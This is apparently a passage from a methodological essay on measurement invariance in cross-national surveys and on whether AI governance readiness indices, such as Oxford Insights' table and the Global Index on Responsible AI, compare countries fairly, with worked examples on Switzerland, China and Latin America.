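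However, the test cannot distinguish a bias that affects every question alike from a real difference in the construct. If all three of B's intercepts are 2.5, B averages 2.9 on every question. A model with A's intercepts then fits perfectly, with trust in B at −0.125, and B ranks below A. Passing the test lets researchers rule out questions that behave differently from the rest, but not a bias that runs through the whole questionnaire.

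### What each level licenses

Researchers test the parts of the model in order, from the loosest requirement to the strictest.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which construct | No scores, only whether the answers have the same structure |
| Metric | The above, plus the loadings | How strongly the construct goes with something else, such as age, among the people of each country |
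| Scalar | The above, plus the intercepts | Country averages |

Metric invariance is like having a Celsius thermometer in one room and a kelvin thermometer in another. A degree is the same size on both, so the raw readings can be used to compare how much each room has warmed up, but not to tell which room is hotter.

Rankings require scalar invariance, as do most studies that relate country averages to an outcome. Metric invariance alone is enough to test whether age is more strongly associated with attitudes to immigration in Germany than in the United States. But when country averages are the data points in a regression, differences in intercepts can bias the result, as Sokolov (2021) explains in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*. Economists who plot readiness scores against jobs or investment also compare country averages.

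Most surveys also offer a few ordered answers, not a continuous scale. For such answers, the common assumption that scalar invariance justifies comparing both the estimated constructs and the raw averages is only partly true, according to *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023). Some researchers therefore add a fourth level, strict invariance, which also requires equal error variances.

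### The test, step by step

The construct has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to set both. They commonly fix one question's loading at 1 in every country and the construct's average at zero in one country. This assumes that the chosen question works the same way everywhere. Breustedt (2018), in *Testing the Measurement Invariance of Political Trust across the Globe*, chose trust in parliament because it was the question most closely related to the others in 22 of 32 countries.

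Some researchers then fit the model to each country separately to catch problems early, while others go straight to a model of all countries at once (*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, 2026). In both cases, the main tool is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which fits one factor model to several groups together.

The factor model predicts the average of every question and how strongly each pair of questions varies together. For questions i and j the predicted covariance is

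cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = λᵢ × λⱼ × var(η)

so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 and a construct variance of 1 imply a covariance of 0.4. The software searches for the values that come closest to the real averages and covariances. In the first run every country has its own loadings and intercepts. The researchers then force the loadings to be equal and fit the model again, and after that they force the intercepts to be equal too. Each constraint makes the fit a little worse. They have to judge whether the damage is small enough to ignore.

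The chi-square test checks whether the model's predictions match the data exactly, so with thousands of respondents it rejects models over trivial discrepancies. Researchers therefore rely more on other statistics. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the questions are unrelated, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, with 0 as the best value. The standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between predicted and observed correlations.

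| Statistic | Good fit | Largest acceptable loss per step | Looser limit for many countries, loadings step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | above 0.95 | fall of 0.01 | fall of 0.02 |
| RMSEA | below about 0.06 | rise of 0.015 | rise of 0.03 |
| SRMR | below 0.08 | rise of 0.03 for loadings, 0.01 for intercepts | no separate limit |

The usual limits on loss of fit come from simulations with two groups, and Sokolov warns that they may be too strict for surveys of more than about ten countries. The same data can fail under these limits and pass under looser ones. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (2026), Oksanen, Osma and colleagues went further and set the limit for overall RMSEA at 0.10.

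Short questionnaires weaken the first step, the test of configural invariance. With three questions, the model has six free parameters to fit six numbers in each country, three variances and three covariances. It always fits perfectly, so the fit statistics cannot reveal a failure. Researchers can only check that all the loadings are positive and reasonably large.

### What researchers do when a level fails

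Scalar invariance usually fails when dozens of countries are compared. Researchers then look for the cause with modification indices, which estimate how much the model's fit would improve if one constraint were dropped for one country. In the invented example, the largest modification index would be for the first question's intercept in country B.

A flagged question may still be sound. *Differential Item Functioning* treats a flag as a reason to inspect the question's content and purpose. Researchers may find a mistranslation and drop the question. They can also test smaller groups of similar countries, or drop the countries that fit worst, though they lose the breadth that made the survey worth running.

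Under partial invariance, researchers let the loadings or intercepts that don't match differ between countries and estimate the construct from the rest. A common rule requires at least half of the questions for each construct to work the same way everywhere. In the example, once B's first intercept is allowed to differ, the other two questions give the correct estimate of trust in B, 0.5. But the method relies on most questions working the same way in both countries. If B's intercepts were 2.5 on two questions and 3.0 on one, B would average 2.9, 2.9 and 3.4. The researchers would probably let the third question's intercept differ, although it is the only one that matches, and wrongly conclude that trust in B is −0.125.

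Alignment starts from the model in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. The software then looks for country averages and variances that leave most of these values nearly equal across countries and a few very different. Methodologists have suggested tolerating non-invariance in up to 20 to 29 percent of the values. Above that, they recommend a simulation in which the researcher generates artificial data from the estimated model, runs alignment again and checks that the recovered country averages correlate at 0.98 or more with those used to generate the data.

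Approximate Bayesian methods require loadings and intercepts to be nearly equal across countries, rather than exactly equal. The researcher assumes in advance that each country's deviation from the average loading or intercept comes from a distribution with mean zero and a small variance. A variance of 0.01 means that 95 percent of deviations fall within about 0.2 of the average. Early work suggested that a variance of 0.05 was small enough, but later simulations found that ranking countries correctly may require 0.005 to 0.01. The approach works best when deviations are small and cancel out, and it can mislead when a few countries are very different.

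### Results from real surveys

Tests on actual surveys have produced mixed results, and scalar invariance has been the hardest level to reach. Lipinski, Meyer-Sahling and colleagues report results for the civil service in *Interpreting Survey Findings*, a chapter of a World Bank handbook.

| Construct | Sample | Same structure | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political trust, four institutions | 35 European and former Soviet countries | All 35 | Three of four questions | Narrowly failed, even in partial form |
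| Political trust (Breustedt) | 32 democracies | 19 countries | 3 countries | 3 countries |
| Liberal notions of democracy (Sokolov) | 60 countries | Broadly held | Failed, partial version doubtful | Failed |
| Authoritarian notions of democracy (Sokolov) | 58 countries | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Civil servants' view of their leaders (Lipinski and colleagues) | 7 countries | Fits by construction | Held | Borderline |
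| Confidence in learning to use AI (Oksanen and colleagues) | 12 countries | Doubtful, RMSEA just above the relaxed limit | Held | Held |

The first row is one of the earlier tests that Breustedt lists. It uses the 2010 Life in Transition Survey, which covered almost 39,000 households and asked respondents to rate their trust in institutions from 1 to 5. In the raw answers, trust in government was highest in Uzbekistan, followed by Tajikistan and Sweden. A political scientist fitted four versions of the trust model to these data. The version with government, parliament, parties and local government had the same structure in all 35 countries, but its intercepts differed.

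Two versions with five institutions did reach partial scalar invariance, in 21 and 29 countries, but only after the researcher freed the intercepts of three of the five questions in every country. The country averages therefore depend on the remaining two questions, fewer than the half that the usual rule requires. In another version, the standardised loading of trust in the courts was 0.86 in Azerbaijan and 0.44 in Sweden. People in many former Soviet states seem to judge the courts along with the government, whereas Swedes judge them more separately. A rating of the courts therefore carries different information in the two countries. Another possible reason for Uzbekistan's first place is that people in an autocracy overstate their trust. The test cannot detect this if they overstate it equally for every institution.

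Breustedt tried to remove the problem of regime type by using only democracies. The data covered 46,315 respondents to the World Values Survey of 2010 to 2014, who answered questions on six institutions. The best model separated representative institutions (government, parliament, parties and the civil service) from implementing ones (courts and police), but it still didn't fit all 32 countries together. One problem was the civil service, whose duties vary by country and which some respondents seem to group with the courts and police. Breustedt dropped that question, allowed for an extra link between parliament and parties, and excluded 13 countries. The structure then held in the remaining 19, with an RMSEA of 0.048.

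Because respondents chose among four ordered answers, Breustedt tested loadings together with thresholds, which replace intercepts and mark the points on an underlying scale where a person moves from one answer to the next. Holding both equal across the 19 countries raised RMSEA sharply, to 0.123. CFI fell only from 0.999 to 0.980, which is within the looser limit, so the conclusion depends on which statistic is used. Breustedt found full invariance only after narrowing the comparison to Poland, Romania and Slovenia.

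The largest of these tests used the same wave of the World Values Survey, with 89,565 respondents in 60 countries. Sokolov examined how essential people consider three liberal notions of democracy: free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. Respondents rated each from 1 to 10. Sweden had the highest average, 9.15, and Lebanon the lowest, 6.52. All three questions had positive loadings in every country, but neither the loadings nor the intercepts were equal across countries. The Bayesian models fitted better the more deviation Sokolov allowed. The loosest setting tried, a variance of 0.1, fitted best and permits deviations of about 0.6 either way.

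The alignment results were more favorable to comparing countries. Between 37 and 55 percent of countries had clearly different intercepts, depending on the question, well above the tolerated share. Yet in simulations, the estimated country averages correlated at more than 0.98 with the true ones, and Sokolov concluded that the averages are approximately comparable. However, the simulated data came from alignment's own estimates, so the simulations show that the method can recover the kind of solution it is designed to find, but not that the real differences between countries follow that pattern. Some countries' ranks also changed considerably between alignment and the simple average, even though the two sets of scores correlated strongly.

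The authoritarian notions were that religious authorities interpret the laws, that the army takes over from an incompetent government, and that people obey their rulers. These failed at the first step, with loadings that differed in size and even in sign from country to country.

In the civil service test, over 21,000 officials in Albania, Bangladesh, Brazil, Chile, Estonia, Kosovo and Nepal rated their direct superior on three statements, such as whether the superior leads by good example. Requiring equal loadings across countries barely affected the fit. Requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.008, just inside the limit, and raised SRMR by 0.018, above the limit of 0.01. Lipinski and colleagues call the evidence for scalar invariance tentative. The evidence was stronger between Chile and Estonia, the two high-income countries, and between Bangladesh and Nepal. Within each country, ratings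 could be compared without difficulty between men and women and between officials with and without a degree.

The same chapter reviews two tests of public service motivation, which covers compassion and commitment to public values. In one, more than 23,000 officials in ten countries answered 16 questions, and the scale never reached scalar invariance. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that factual questions, such as whether an official had a performance evaluation last year, should be more comparable across countries than culturally loaded ones. That is plausible, but they did not test any factual questions.

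The study by Oksanen and colleagues comes closest to the subject of AI readiness. Its five questions ask people how confident they are that they can understand AI technologies and learn to use them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparison of 12 countries uses 13,796 people, while the study's total of 20,173 observations also includes five extra Finnish samples. CFI went from 0.989 to 0.988 when loadings were held equal across countries, and to 0.979 when intercepts were held equal too. This second fall, of 0.009, is only just small enough to pass. Strict invariance failed, and the starting model had an RMSEA of 0.109, which is above even the relaxed limit.

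Oksanen and colleagues conclude that the scale works equivalently across countries. The result is good for a test of this kind, but the scale's design made it easier to achieve. All five questions start with "I'm confident in my ability", and the answers correlate at about 0.8. People who tend to agree with statements in general would score higher on all five, and the test cannot distinguish that habit from real confidence. Brazil and South Africa have the highest averages, 28.7 and 28.1 out of 35, against 19.3 for Japan, but the Brazilian and South African samples overrepresent educated people with good digital access. Passing an invariance test doesn't correct for this, so the scores do not show that Brazilians as a whole are more confident than the Japanese.

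### Whether invariance is necessary

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that methodologists exaggerate the problem and misunderstand its cause. They say non-invariance arises mainly because survey scales have a top and a bottom and countries differ in their averages, and it need not mean that people understand the questions differently.

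On a scale from a to b, a country whose average is m cannot have a variance larger than (b − m)(m − a). Sweden's average of 9.15 on the liberal notions of democracy limits its standard deviation to 2.6, while Lebanon's average of 6.52 allows up to 4.4. Because Swedish answers can vary less, they can also covary less, so loadings can differ between the two countries even if Swedes and Lebanese understand the questions identically.

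Welzel had already made a broader case in a 2016 reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. He objected to discarding a measure because its questions correlate poorly when the measure has strong "external linkages", meaning that it correlates with the things theory says it should. On this view, an index of values that predicts democracy across a hundred countries must capture something real, whatever the results of a factor model. Welzel and colleagues also treat many such measures as formative, which would make the factor model the wrong test.

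Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel and colleagues never properly justify the formative reading and do not discuss its drawbacks for anyone checking whether an instrument is valid.

The threshold model Breustedt used treats each answer as a range on an underlying scale with no top or bottom, which is meant to deal with answers crowding at the ends of the response scale. Full invariance still failed across the 19 countries, so although limited scales can produce non-invariance, they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Against the Mainstream*, their later response, Welzel and colleagues maintain that they have a mathematical proof of the artefact, but a proof that limited scales can cause non-invariance does not show that they caused it in a particular survey.

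Poortinga and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree with Welzel that mechanical use of factor models can mislead, but they use simulations and World Values Survey data to show that an expected correlation with an outside variable can contain systematic error. Sokolov's measure of authoritarian notions illustrates this. National scores are associated with political repression and religiosity, as theory predicts (standardised effects of 0.56 and 0.37), but also with the share of people who tend to say yes (0.26). Sokolov reasonably takes this as a sign that substance outweighs error, but a ranking based on these scores would still place countries with many yes-sayers too high.

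Some psychometricians reject the idea that averages can be compared only if invariance holds. When it fails, they argue, researchers have to decide what the comparison means, and no statistical rule favours partial invariance over alignment or other methods. They also defend using a model that forces equal values on all countries even when it does not fit. In the invented example, B averaged 2.9, 3.4 and 3.4 on the three questions, and A averaged 3.0 on each. Partial invariance sets the first question aside and puts B ahead by 0.4 points on the answer scale. Averaging all three questions reduces the gap to 0.23. If a translator botched the first question, the larger gap is right. But if people in B really have less confidence in that one institution, setting the question aside discards part of what the survey was meant to measure.

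Other psychometricians have shown that invariance is not sufficient for a valid comparison either. A uniform shift like the one in the earlier example can make a comparison invalid even when invariance holds. Interviews in which respondents explain how they understood a question can reveal some of the problems that statistical tests miss. Bratt takes a middle position in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, arguing that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of average scores.

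Welzel's side has the better case on whether a measure broadly goes with democracy or income across many countries, because moderate errors in individual scores will often leave the direction of such a relationship intact. Rankings are more sensitive to error, which favours the critics. A bias of a few tenths of a point hardly changes a correlation across 60 countries, but it can reverse the order of two countries ranked next to each other. Researchers can measure that risk by estimating how far the intercepts differ and ranking the countries again under simple averages, partial invariance and alignment. A country's lead over another is more credible if it holds under all three.

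## Testing invariance when each country is a single observation

Invariance tests work on surveys because about a thousand people in each country answer the same questions. An AI governance readiness index has only one row per country, and the 2025 Oxford table has 195 rows. Nobody can check whether the indicators correlate in Switzerland as they do in Serbia, because a correlation can't be calculated from one row.

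### What one row per country rules out

A loading in the factor model describes how answers vary among people who differ on the construct. An index has only one score per country on each indicator, so it contains no variation within a country. Each score depends on an intercept, a loading, the country's level of the construct and some error. For one country, a researcher would have 69 scores and 139 unknowns (69 intercepts, 69 loadings and the country's level of the construct), before counting the errors.

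Researchers can work around having only one observation per country by pooling countries into groups, such as regions or income bands, and testing whether the indicators measure readiness the same way in each group. This can show that an item understates readiness across Latin America, but not that it does so in Switzerland alone, which anyone comparing Switzerland with Portugal needs to know.

Grouping countries still leaves too few in each group to test invariance. Splitting 195 countries into four groups gives about 50 each, while 69 indicators have 2,415 distinct variances and covariances. A covariance matrix computed from 50 countries has at most 49 independent dimensions, so the 69-by-69 matrix is singular and the usual estimation method fails. The six pillar scores have only 21 variances and covariances, which 50 countries could just about support, but averaging the indicators into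 pillars would hide the item-level bias that the test is meant to find. Regional groups are even smaller, since Oxford's nine regions average 22 countries and North America contains only Canada and the United States.

The countries are also not independent of each other. Iida and colleagues attribute the European Union's strength in policy capacity, governance and resilience to its AI legislation. If one law raises the scores of all 27 members, those 27 observations provide less information than they would if each country had decided separately.

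This probably explains why an arXiv search for invariance or item-bias tests of AI indices returned only tests of survey scales. The search did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so a test of an index may exist elsewhere. One of the survey papers, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), covers public support for military AI in nine countries. Requiring equal loadings barely changed the fit, but requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.015 in the single-factor model, more than the usual limit of 0.01. The researchers advise some caution in comparing national averages and rely mainly on relationships within each country. An index publisher can't rely on such relationships because an index only compares countries with each other.

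Zhang and Khanam (2026), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, state that no validated instrument yet exists for systematically comparing governments' approaches to AI. They built one from 72 policy documents in eight jurisdictions and report that it passes checks of validity over time and agrees with established benchmarks. However, two indices can also agree because they share a bias, and eight jurisdictions are too few to divide into groups for a test of invariance.

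### Parts of readiness or signs of it

Whether the factor model is even the right test depends on the distinction between reflective and formative indicators, which Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox set out in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* (1991). Ratings of the courts and the police are reflective, because the trust comes first and the ratings follow from it. Income and education are formative, because together they make up socio-economic status. The factor model describes reflective indicators. For formative ones the equation runs the other way:

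η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

The γ (gamma) terms are the weights of the parts, and ζ (zeta) is whatever belongs to the construct but nobody measured.

Reflective indicators have to correlate with one another because they share a cause, and dropping one of several good ones only reduces precision somewhat. Formative indicators can correlate positively, negatively or not at all, and dropping one changes the construct. Cronbach's alpha, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of how good a formative index is.

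Welzel's defence of measures with strong external linkages rests partly on this distinction, since the parts of a formative index need not cohere equally well in every country. The publisher of a readiness index could make the same defence more easily, because it is much easier to believe that readiness consists of things like broadband subscriptions, patents and data protection laws than that it is a hidden quantity that causes them.

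The defence puts the burden on the publisher to show that the same parts, with the same weights, make up readiness everywhere. Levy Yeyati doubts that they do, and points out that AI readiness looks different where most people go online by phone and applications have to work offline. In such a country, a good low-bandwidth tool for rural clinics might add nothing to the score, while the lack of fixed broadband would lower it.

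Testing invariance is harder for an index than for a survey scale, because the weights cannot be estimated from the parts alone. A researcher would have to choose an outcome that readiness is supposed to produce, regress it on the parts separately in each group of countries, and compare the coefficients. With 50 countries per group and Oxford's 14 dimensions, there would be fewer than four countries for each coefficient. The outcome would also have to be comparable across countries.

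Levy Yeyati proposes an Adaptive AI Readiness Index that would measure every country on a common foundation of infrastructure, skills and institutions, and let each add tracks that suit its priorities, such as innovation, social resilience or development. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this would make countries harder to compare. Two countries on different tracks could be ranked only on the foundation, the part they share.

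A formative index still needs sound indicators. If a published AI strategy counts as part of readiness, the researchers have to be as likely to find and credit one in Peru as in Ireland. This can be tested one indicator at a time.

### A test for one indicator at a time

Differential item functioning means that an item gives different results for groups that are equal on the construct. Suppose an indicator records whether a government has published a risk assessment method for AI. The usual model for such a yes-or-no item is

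log(P / (1 − P)) = aη − b + gG

P is the probability that the index credits the country with the item, and η is the country's readiness. The slope a is how strongly the item is related to readiness, b is how hard the item is to obtain, and G is 1 for countries in the group being checked for bias and 0 for the rest. The term g is the bias. If g is zero, equally ready countries have the same chance of being credited with the item, whichever group they are in.

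If a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and g = −1.2, and the group is Latin America, a Latin American country with η = 1 has a 45 percent chance of getting the credit, compared with 73 percent for an equally ready country elsewhere.

Oxford Insights publishes its full dataset, so a researcher could run the test on the current edition:

1. Choose the group and the suspect indicators before looking at the scores, for example Latin America and the Caribbean (33 countries) and the items that depend on finding government documents.
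2. Estimate each country's readiness from its other indicators, leaving out the item under test. Counts such as broadband subscriptions make the best basis, since a research team cannot overlook them.
3. Fit the model without g and then with it, and check whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. A further term, hηG, would pick up a bias that grows or shrinks with readiness.
4. Convert g into probabilities, as above, to see whether it is large enough to matter.
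5. Remove the flagged items from the matching score and repeat, because biased items distort the matching.
6. Send someone who reads the language to look for the missing documents.

Items with several levels need the ordered version of the same model. The serious obstacle is again the number of countries. For an item that half the countries have, the standard error of g is roughly

√(4/n₁ + 4/n₂)

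where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of countries in the two groups. To catch a bias four times out of five at the usual 5 percent level, g has to be about 2.8 times its standard error.

| Group sizes | Standard error of g | Smallest bias the test would usually catch | Effect on an equally ready country with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50, one item | 0.40 | 1.12 | Chance falls to 25 percent |
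| 50 and 50, corrected for 69 items | 0.40 | 1.69 | Chance falls to 16 percent |
| 200 and 200, one item | 0.20 | 0.56 | Chance falls to 36 percent |

The correction in the second row matters because testing all 69 indicators at the 5 percent level would flag three or four by chance. The third row is unattainable because there are fewer than 400 countries. These figures are also slightly optimistic, because matching on readiness widens the standard error. The test can therefore detect large bias in a few items that a researcher already had reason to suspect, but it cannot rule out moderate bias in an index. Like the survey tests, it also misses bias that lowers every indicator in a region, because that bias lowers the matching score too and g comes out near zero.

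### Switzerland's 39 points

Matching also helps in assessing a single country, although not conclusively. Switzerland ranks 26th in Oxford's corrected table of January 2026. Its Governance score of 89.20 is the 15th highest, but its Policy Capacity score of 39.00 is the lowest in the top 50 and the same as Libya's. Egypt and Serbia score 100 on Policy Capacity.

The table below gives ranks recomputed from the published pillar scores, first with all six pillars weighted equally and then without Policy Capacity.

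| Country | Policy Capacity | Governance | Published rank | Rank with six equal pillars | Rank without Policy Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 39.00 | 89.20 | 26 | 38 | 18 |
| Serbia | 100.00 | 78.64 | 40 | 36 | 53 |
| Egypt | 100.00 | 67.50 | 52 | 44 | 57 |

Leaving out Policy Capacity, one of the six pillars, raises Switzerland's average score from 65.39 to 70.67 and its rank from 38th to 18th. Small score changes could alter the new rank, because Portugal, Italy, Brazil and Finland follow within 0.15 points. Those four and Estonia are the five countries closest to Switzerland on the other pillars. Their Policy Capacity scores range from 57.50 to 96.00 and average 78.3, about 39 points above Switzerland's.

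The pillar's definition suggests why. Iida and colleagues look for effective AI policies that follow a clear national vision, resources assigned to that vision, and international cooperation. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend existing laws sector by sector, and it did not propose a general AI act. A country that works this way produces fewer documents announcing a national vision.

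*Position* (2025), a paper against giving human personality tests to language models, describes two possibilities when an instrument works differently in two groups. Either the test is flawed or the construct differs between them. For Switzerland, the answer depends on whether a national vision is part of policy capacity or a sign of it. If it is part of capacity, Switzerland lacks that part and its low score is correct by definition, though "capacity" is then an odd name for the pillar. If it is a sign, the score is misleading, because the Swiss government may be able to make AI policy without writing the document that other capable governments write.

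Iida and colleagues' own theory of change supports the second reading. In that theory, a government uses its policy capacity to pull the other levers, beginning with governance measures and infrastructure. A country with little capacity should therefore score badly on governance, but Switzerland scores very well. This argument is not conclusive, because a high Governance score may owe a lot to general legal institutions that Switzerland had long before AI became a concern. A government that has relied on those institutions may still struggle to produce a coordinated AI policy quickly.

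The pillar is evidence that Switzerland in 2025 lacked much of the national AI planning that Oxford Insights looks for, but not that Swiss officials are less able to make AI policy than Serbian or Egyptian ones. A score of 100 is the top of the scale, which Australia and the United Kingdom also reach, and it does not distinguish a government that has carried out its plan from one that has only published it.

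### Paper and practice

The Global Index on Responsible AI has the best data on the difference between having a framework and acting on it, because its second edition records the two separately. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the press release for that edition, reports evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases with an active framework. In the Global South the figure is 45 percent.

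The release doesn't report an implementation rate for the Global North, but one can be estimated from its other figures. The average index scores (55 in the North, 27 in the South and about 35 overall) imply that the North makes up a little over a quarter of the 135 countries. Northern countries have frameworks covering an average of 11.1 topics, compared with 4.7 for Southern countries. Together, these figures imply a Northern implementation rate of about two-thirds.

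So the same item carries different information in different places. Researchers would expect to find six or seven of every ten frameworks in operation in a Northern country, and four or five in a Southern one. An index that gives a point for each framework therefore overstates how much governing the South does compared with the North. This bias favors poorer countries, whereas the usual complaint is that indices treat them unfairly.

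Part of the gap may close with time, because recent frameworks have had less time to take effect. Since the first edition, the average number of topics covered in Southern countries has risen from 2.5 to 4.7, so nearly half of that coverage is new, compared with about a quarter in the North. Some of the gap may also come from a lack of disclosure, since only 18 percent of countries require governments to publish which algorithmic systems they use, and researchers cannot record activity that nobody reports.

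Implementation also varies by subject. Across the 39 African countries in the index, researchers found implementation for 65.52 percent of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20.45 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. Training programmes are presumably easier to start than ethics oversight, and easier to see. Two countries with the same number of frameworks could therefore differ widely in practice if one's frameworks cover skills and the other's cover ethics.

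Iida and colleagues describe a similar drop-off in Sub-Saharan Africa, where 29 countries have an AI strategy in place or under development. Thirteen countries commit to monitoring risks in their strategies, and four include a detailed method for assessing them. A yes-or-no item on whether a country has a strategy would treat most of the 29 alike.

Having a national AI strategy is also becoming a less informative item over time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. When only a few governments had a strategy, having one indicated unusual interest or staff. As templates and foreign advisers become easier to find, a government can publish one with much less capacity. In the item model, the difficulty b has fallen, and the discrimination a has probably fallen too. Levy Yeyati adds,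 on anecdotal evidence, that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to be visible in indices such as Oxford's, even when the budget for carrying them out was negligible.

Countries can also act without a written framework, as the Swiss case suggests. The Global Center counted 71 countries with some framework on AI literacy and 106 with evidence of some activity, so at least 35 were active without a framework. On local-language technology, 52 governments led initiatives, while 47 countries had frameworks on cultural and linguistic diversity. For these topics, it would be wrong in many cases to treat a missing framework as inaction, though some of the activity is probably slight.

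### What outsiders can see

Researchers can score only the documents and projects they find, a problem often called visibility bias. According to UCLA, the earlier three-pillar edition of the Oxford index scored a government's vision using two policy portals, one run by the OECD and one by a UN institute. A government whose strategy was missing from both would have lost those points. Levy Yeyati's complaint about Spanish and Portuguese documents is a version of the same problem.

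Iida and colleagues think their own index ranks China too low, at 8th, because access to information is limited. They also point out that China's technology sector works largely apart from Western platforms. They attribute China's rise to 8th place partly to a growing body of evidence, so some of the improvement may come from outsiders seeing more.

The effect probably falls mostly on one pillar. China scores between 74.67 and 92.50 on five pillars but 49.02 on Public Sector Adoption, just ahead of Burkina Faso. If that score equalled the average of the other five, China would rise from 12th to 3rd with equal weights. There is no evidence that it should equal that average. The calculation only indicates how much China's rank depends on the pillar that outsiders find hardest to observe.

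Two Chinese indices rank China higher than Oxford's does. The one China Daily covered in July 2026 ranks it second, behind the United States, and AGILE, produced by a Beijing team, ranked it first. Chinese researchers have better access to Chinese documents, but they may also choose indicators that favor China or judge their own government leniently, so their rankings can't be used to measure the error in Oxford's.

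Oxford ranks Kyrgyzstan 119th, with 16.00 for Policy Capacity and 30.98 for Governance. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, Kyrgyzstan scores 51.64, second in Asia after Japan and ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China. The two indices define governance differently, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by definitions alone. The Global Center on AI Governance hired one local expert in each country to gather the evidence. Kyrgyzstan's expert may have found rules that a team in Britain missed, or may have applied the criteria more generously than Singapore's expert did. With only one expert per country, it is impossible to tell whether a high score reflects generous scoring or good governance.

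Publishers could accept weaker evidence from secretive governments, but that would shift the bias to open governments, which would have to document what secretive ones could merely announce. Iida and colleagues instead leave the score unchanged and state in the text that it is probably too low, but they make no such statement about smaller countries whose evidence may be just as hard to reach. Stating the problem is more honest than relaxing the standard, though few readers of a ranking will see the note.

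### Why a regional gap is not evidence of bias

Visibility bias is one explanation for low scores in Latin America. Levy Yeyati regressed each of seven indices on the logarithm of income per person and an indicator for Latin America and the Caribbean. Countries in the region score lower on average than countries elsewhere with the same income, by 9.0 points on the Oxford index, 6.4 on the IMF's, 10.0 on AGILE and 12.7 on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Oxford gap is as large as the expected gap between two countries outside the region when one has 3.6 times the other's income per person.

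If the dataset lists most countries twice, the estimated gaps are unaffected, but their standard errors are too small by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for this would leave the evidence for the Oxford gap fairly convincing, with the p-value rising from 0.001 to about 0.02. The evidence for the IMF gap would no longer be convincing, because its p-value would rise from 0.012 to about 0.08. Levy Yeyati also reports a gap of 1.4 points on Stanford's index but writes in a footnote to the same paper that Stanford covers no Latin American countries, so at least one of these claims is wrong.

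Suppose the Oxford gap is real. It still has two components:

gap = true difference in readiness + difference in bias

The region's nine-point shortfall could be all bias or all true difference. The region could also be 15 points less ready, with a bias of 6 points in its favour because its governments are good at publishing strategies. The regression estimates only the sum of the true difference and the bias, so it can't separate them. Controlling for income doesn't solve this, since countries with equal incomes can differ in schooling, inequality or how well the state works, and any of these could make a region less ready.

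In some passages, Levy Yeyati leans towards bias as the explanation, describing the region's results as often a matter of mismeasurement. Elsewhere, the same paper concludes that coverage gaps and biased metrics do not change the basic picture of a region falling behind. The second conclusion is more cautious, but the regressions cannot establish either.

Separating the components takes other evidence, and Oxford's published pillars allow a rough version of the matching test. The twelve countries in Latin America and the Caribbean with the highest averages on the five pillars other than Policy Capacity, from Brazil down to Jamaica, average 64.3 on Policy Capacity. Each can be matched with the nearest country above and the nearest below it on the same five pillars from outside the region. These matches average 60.5 on Policy Capacity. If Oxford's researchers were overlooking policy documents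 in the region more than elsewhere, the twelve should score lower than their matches, but they score 3.8 points higher. With so few countries, that difference has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so a moderate bias could still be there. The comparison would also miss a bias that lowered the twelve countries' scores on both Policy Capacity and Governance, because Governance is one of the matching pillars.

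A second check is to compare the region's countries by language. The 12 English-speaking countries average 14.5 for Policy Capacity and the 19 Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries average 44.5, although a bias against documents in Spanish and Portuguese would lower only the second group's scores. This doesn't disprove the bias, because most of the English-speaking countries are very small, and small governments write fewer strategies. But language cannot be the main reason for the region's low average on this pillar.

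The regression for the Global Index on Responsible AI points the same way. If foreign teams were missing local documents, the gap should be smaller in an index that relies on local researchers, as this one does in its second edition. Levy Yeyati's estimate for this index is the largest of the seven, but it uses data from before that edition. The region's leading countries nonetheless do well in the second edition. Brazil ranks 11th in the world and Chile 14th, compared with 22nd and 50th in Oxford's table, and Uruguay and Colombia both score higher than the United States.

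A publisher could measure the bias directly by having researchers who read the local language rescore a sample of countries without seeing the original scores, then counting the documents the first team missed. Each document is an observation, so the small number of countries matters less. Thirty countries with 20 document items each would give 600 comparisons. The effective number is smaller because scores for the same country are not independent, but it is still far larger than in any test with one row per country.

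Regional indices avoid part of the problem. The Latin American AI Index, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence publishes with the UN's economic commission for the region, covers 19 countries, and Chile led its 2025 edition ahead of Brazil and Uruguay. If a bias lowers every country in a region by the same amount, it cancels when two of them are compared:

(true score of A + bias) − (true score of B + bias) = true score of A − true score of B

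Bias shared by a region's countries also cancels out in a global index when a reader compares only neighbours. Bias that differs within the region does not cancel out, and it might differ between Brazil and its Spanish-speaking neighbours or between large states and small islands. A regional index is therefore useful mainly because its indicators and researchers can cover deployments and documents that a global team would miss. It cannot show whether Latin America lags behind the rest of the world, because it includes no countries from elsewhere.

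## Response styles in surveys that feed the indices

Some index figures are averages of many survey responses. Six of the 29 items in the IMF's index come from the WEF Executive Opinion Survey, in which business executives rate their own economy from 1 to 7. Executives in two countries can face the same conditions and still give different average ratings, because people use rating scales differently.

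### Habits of rating

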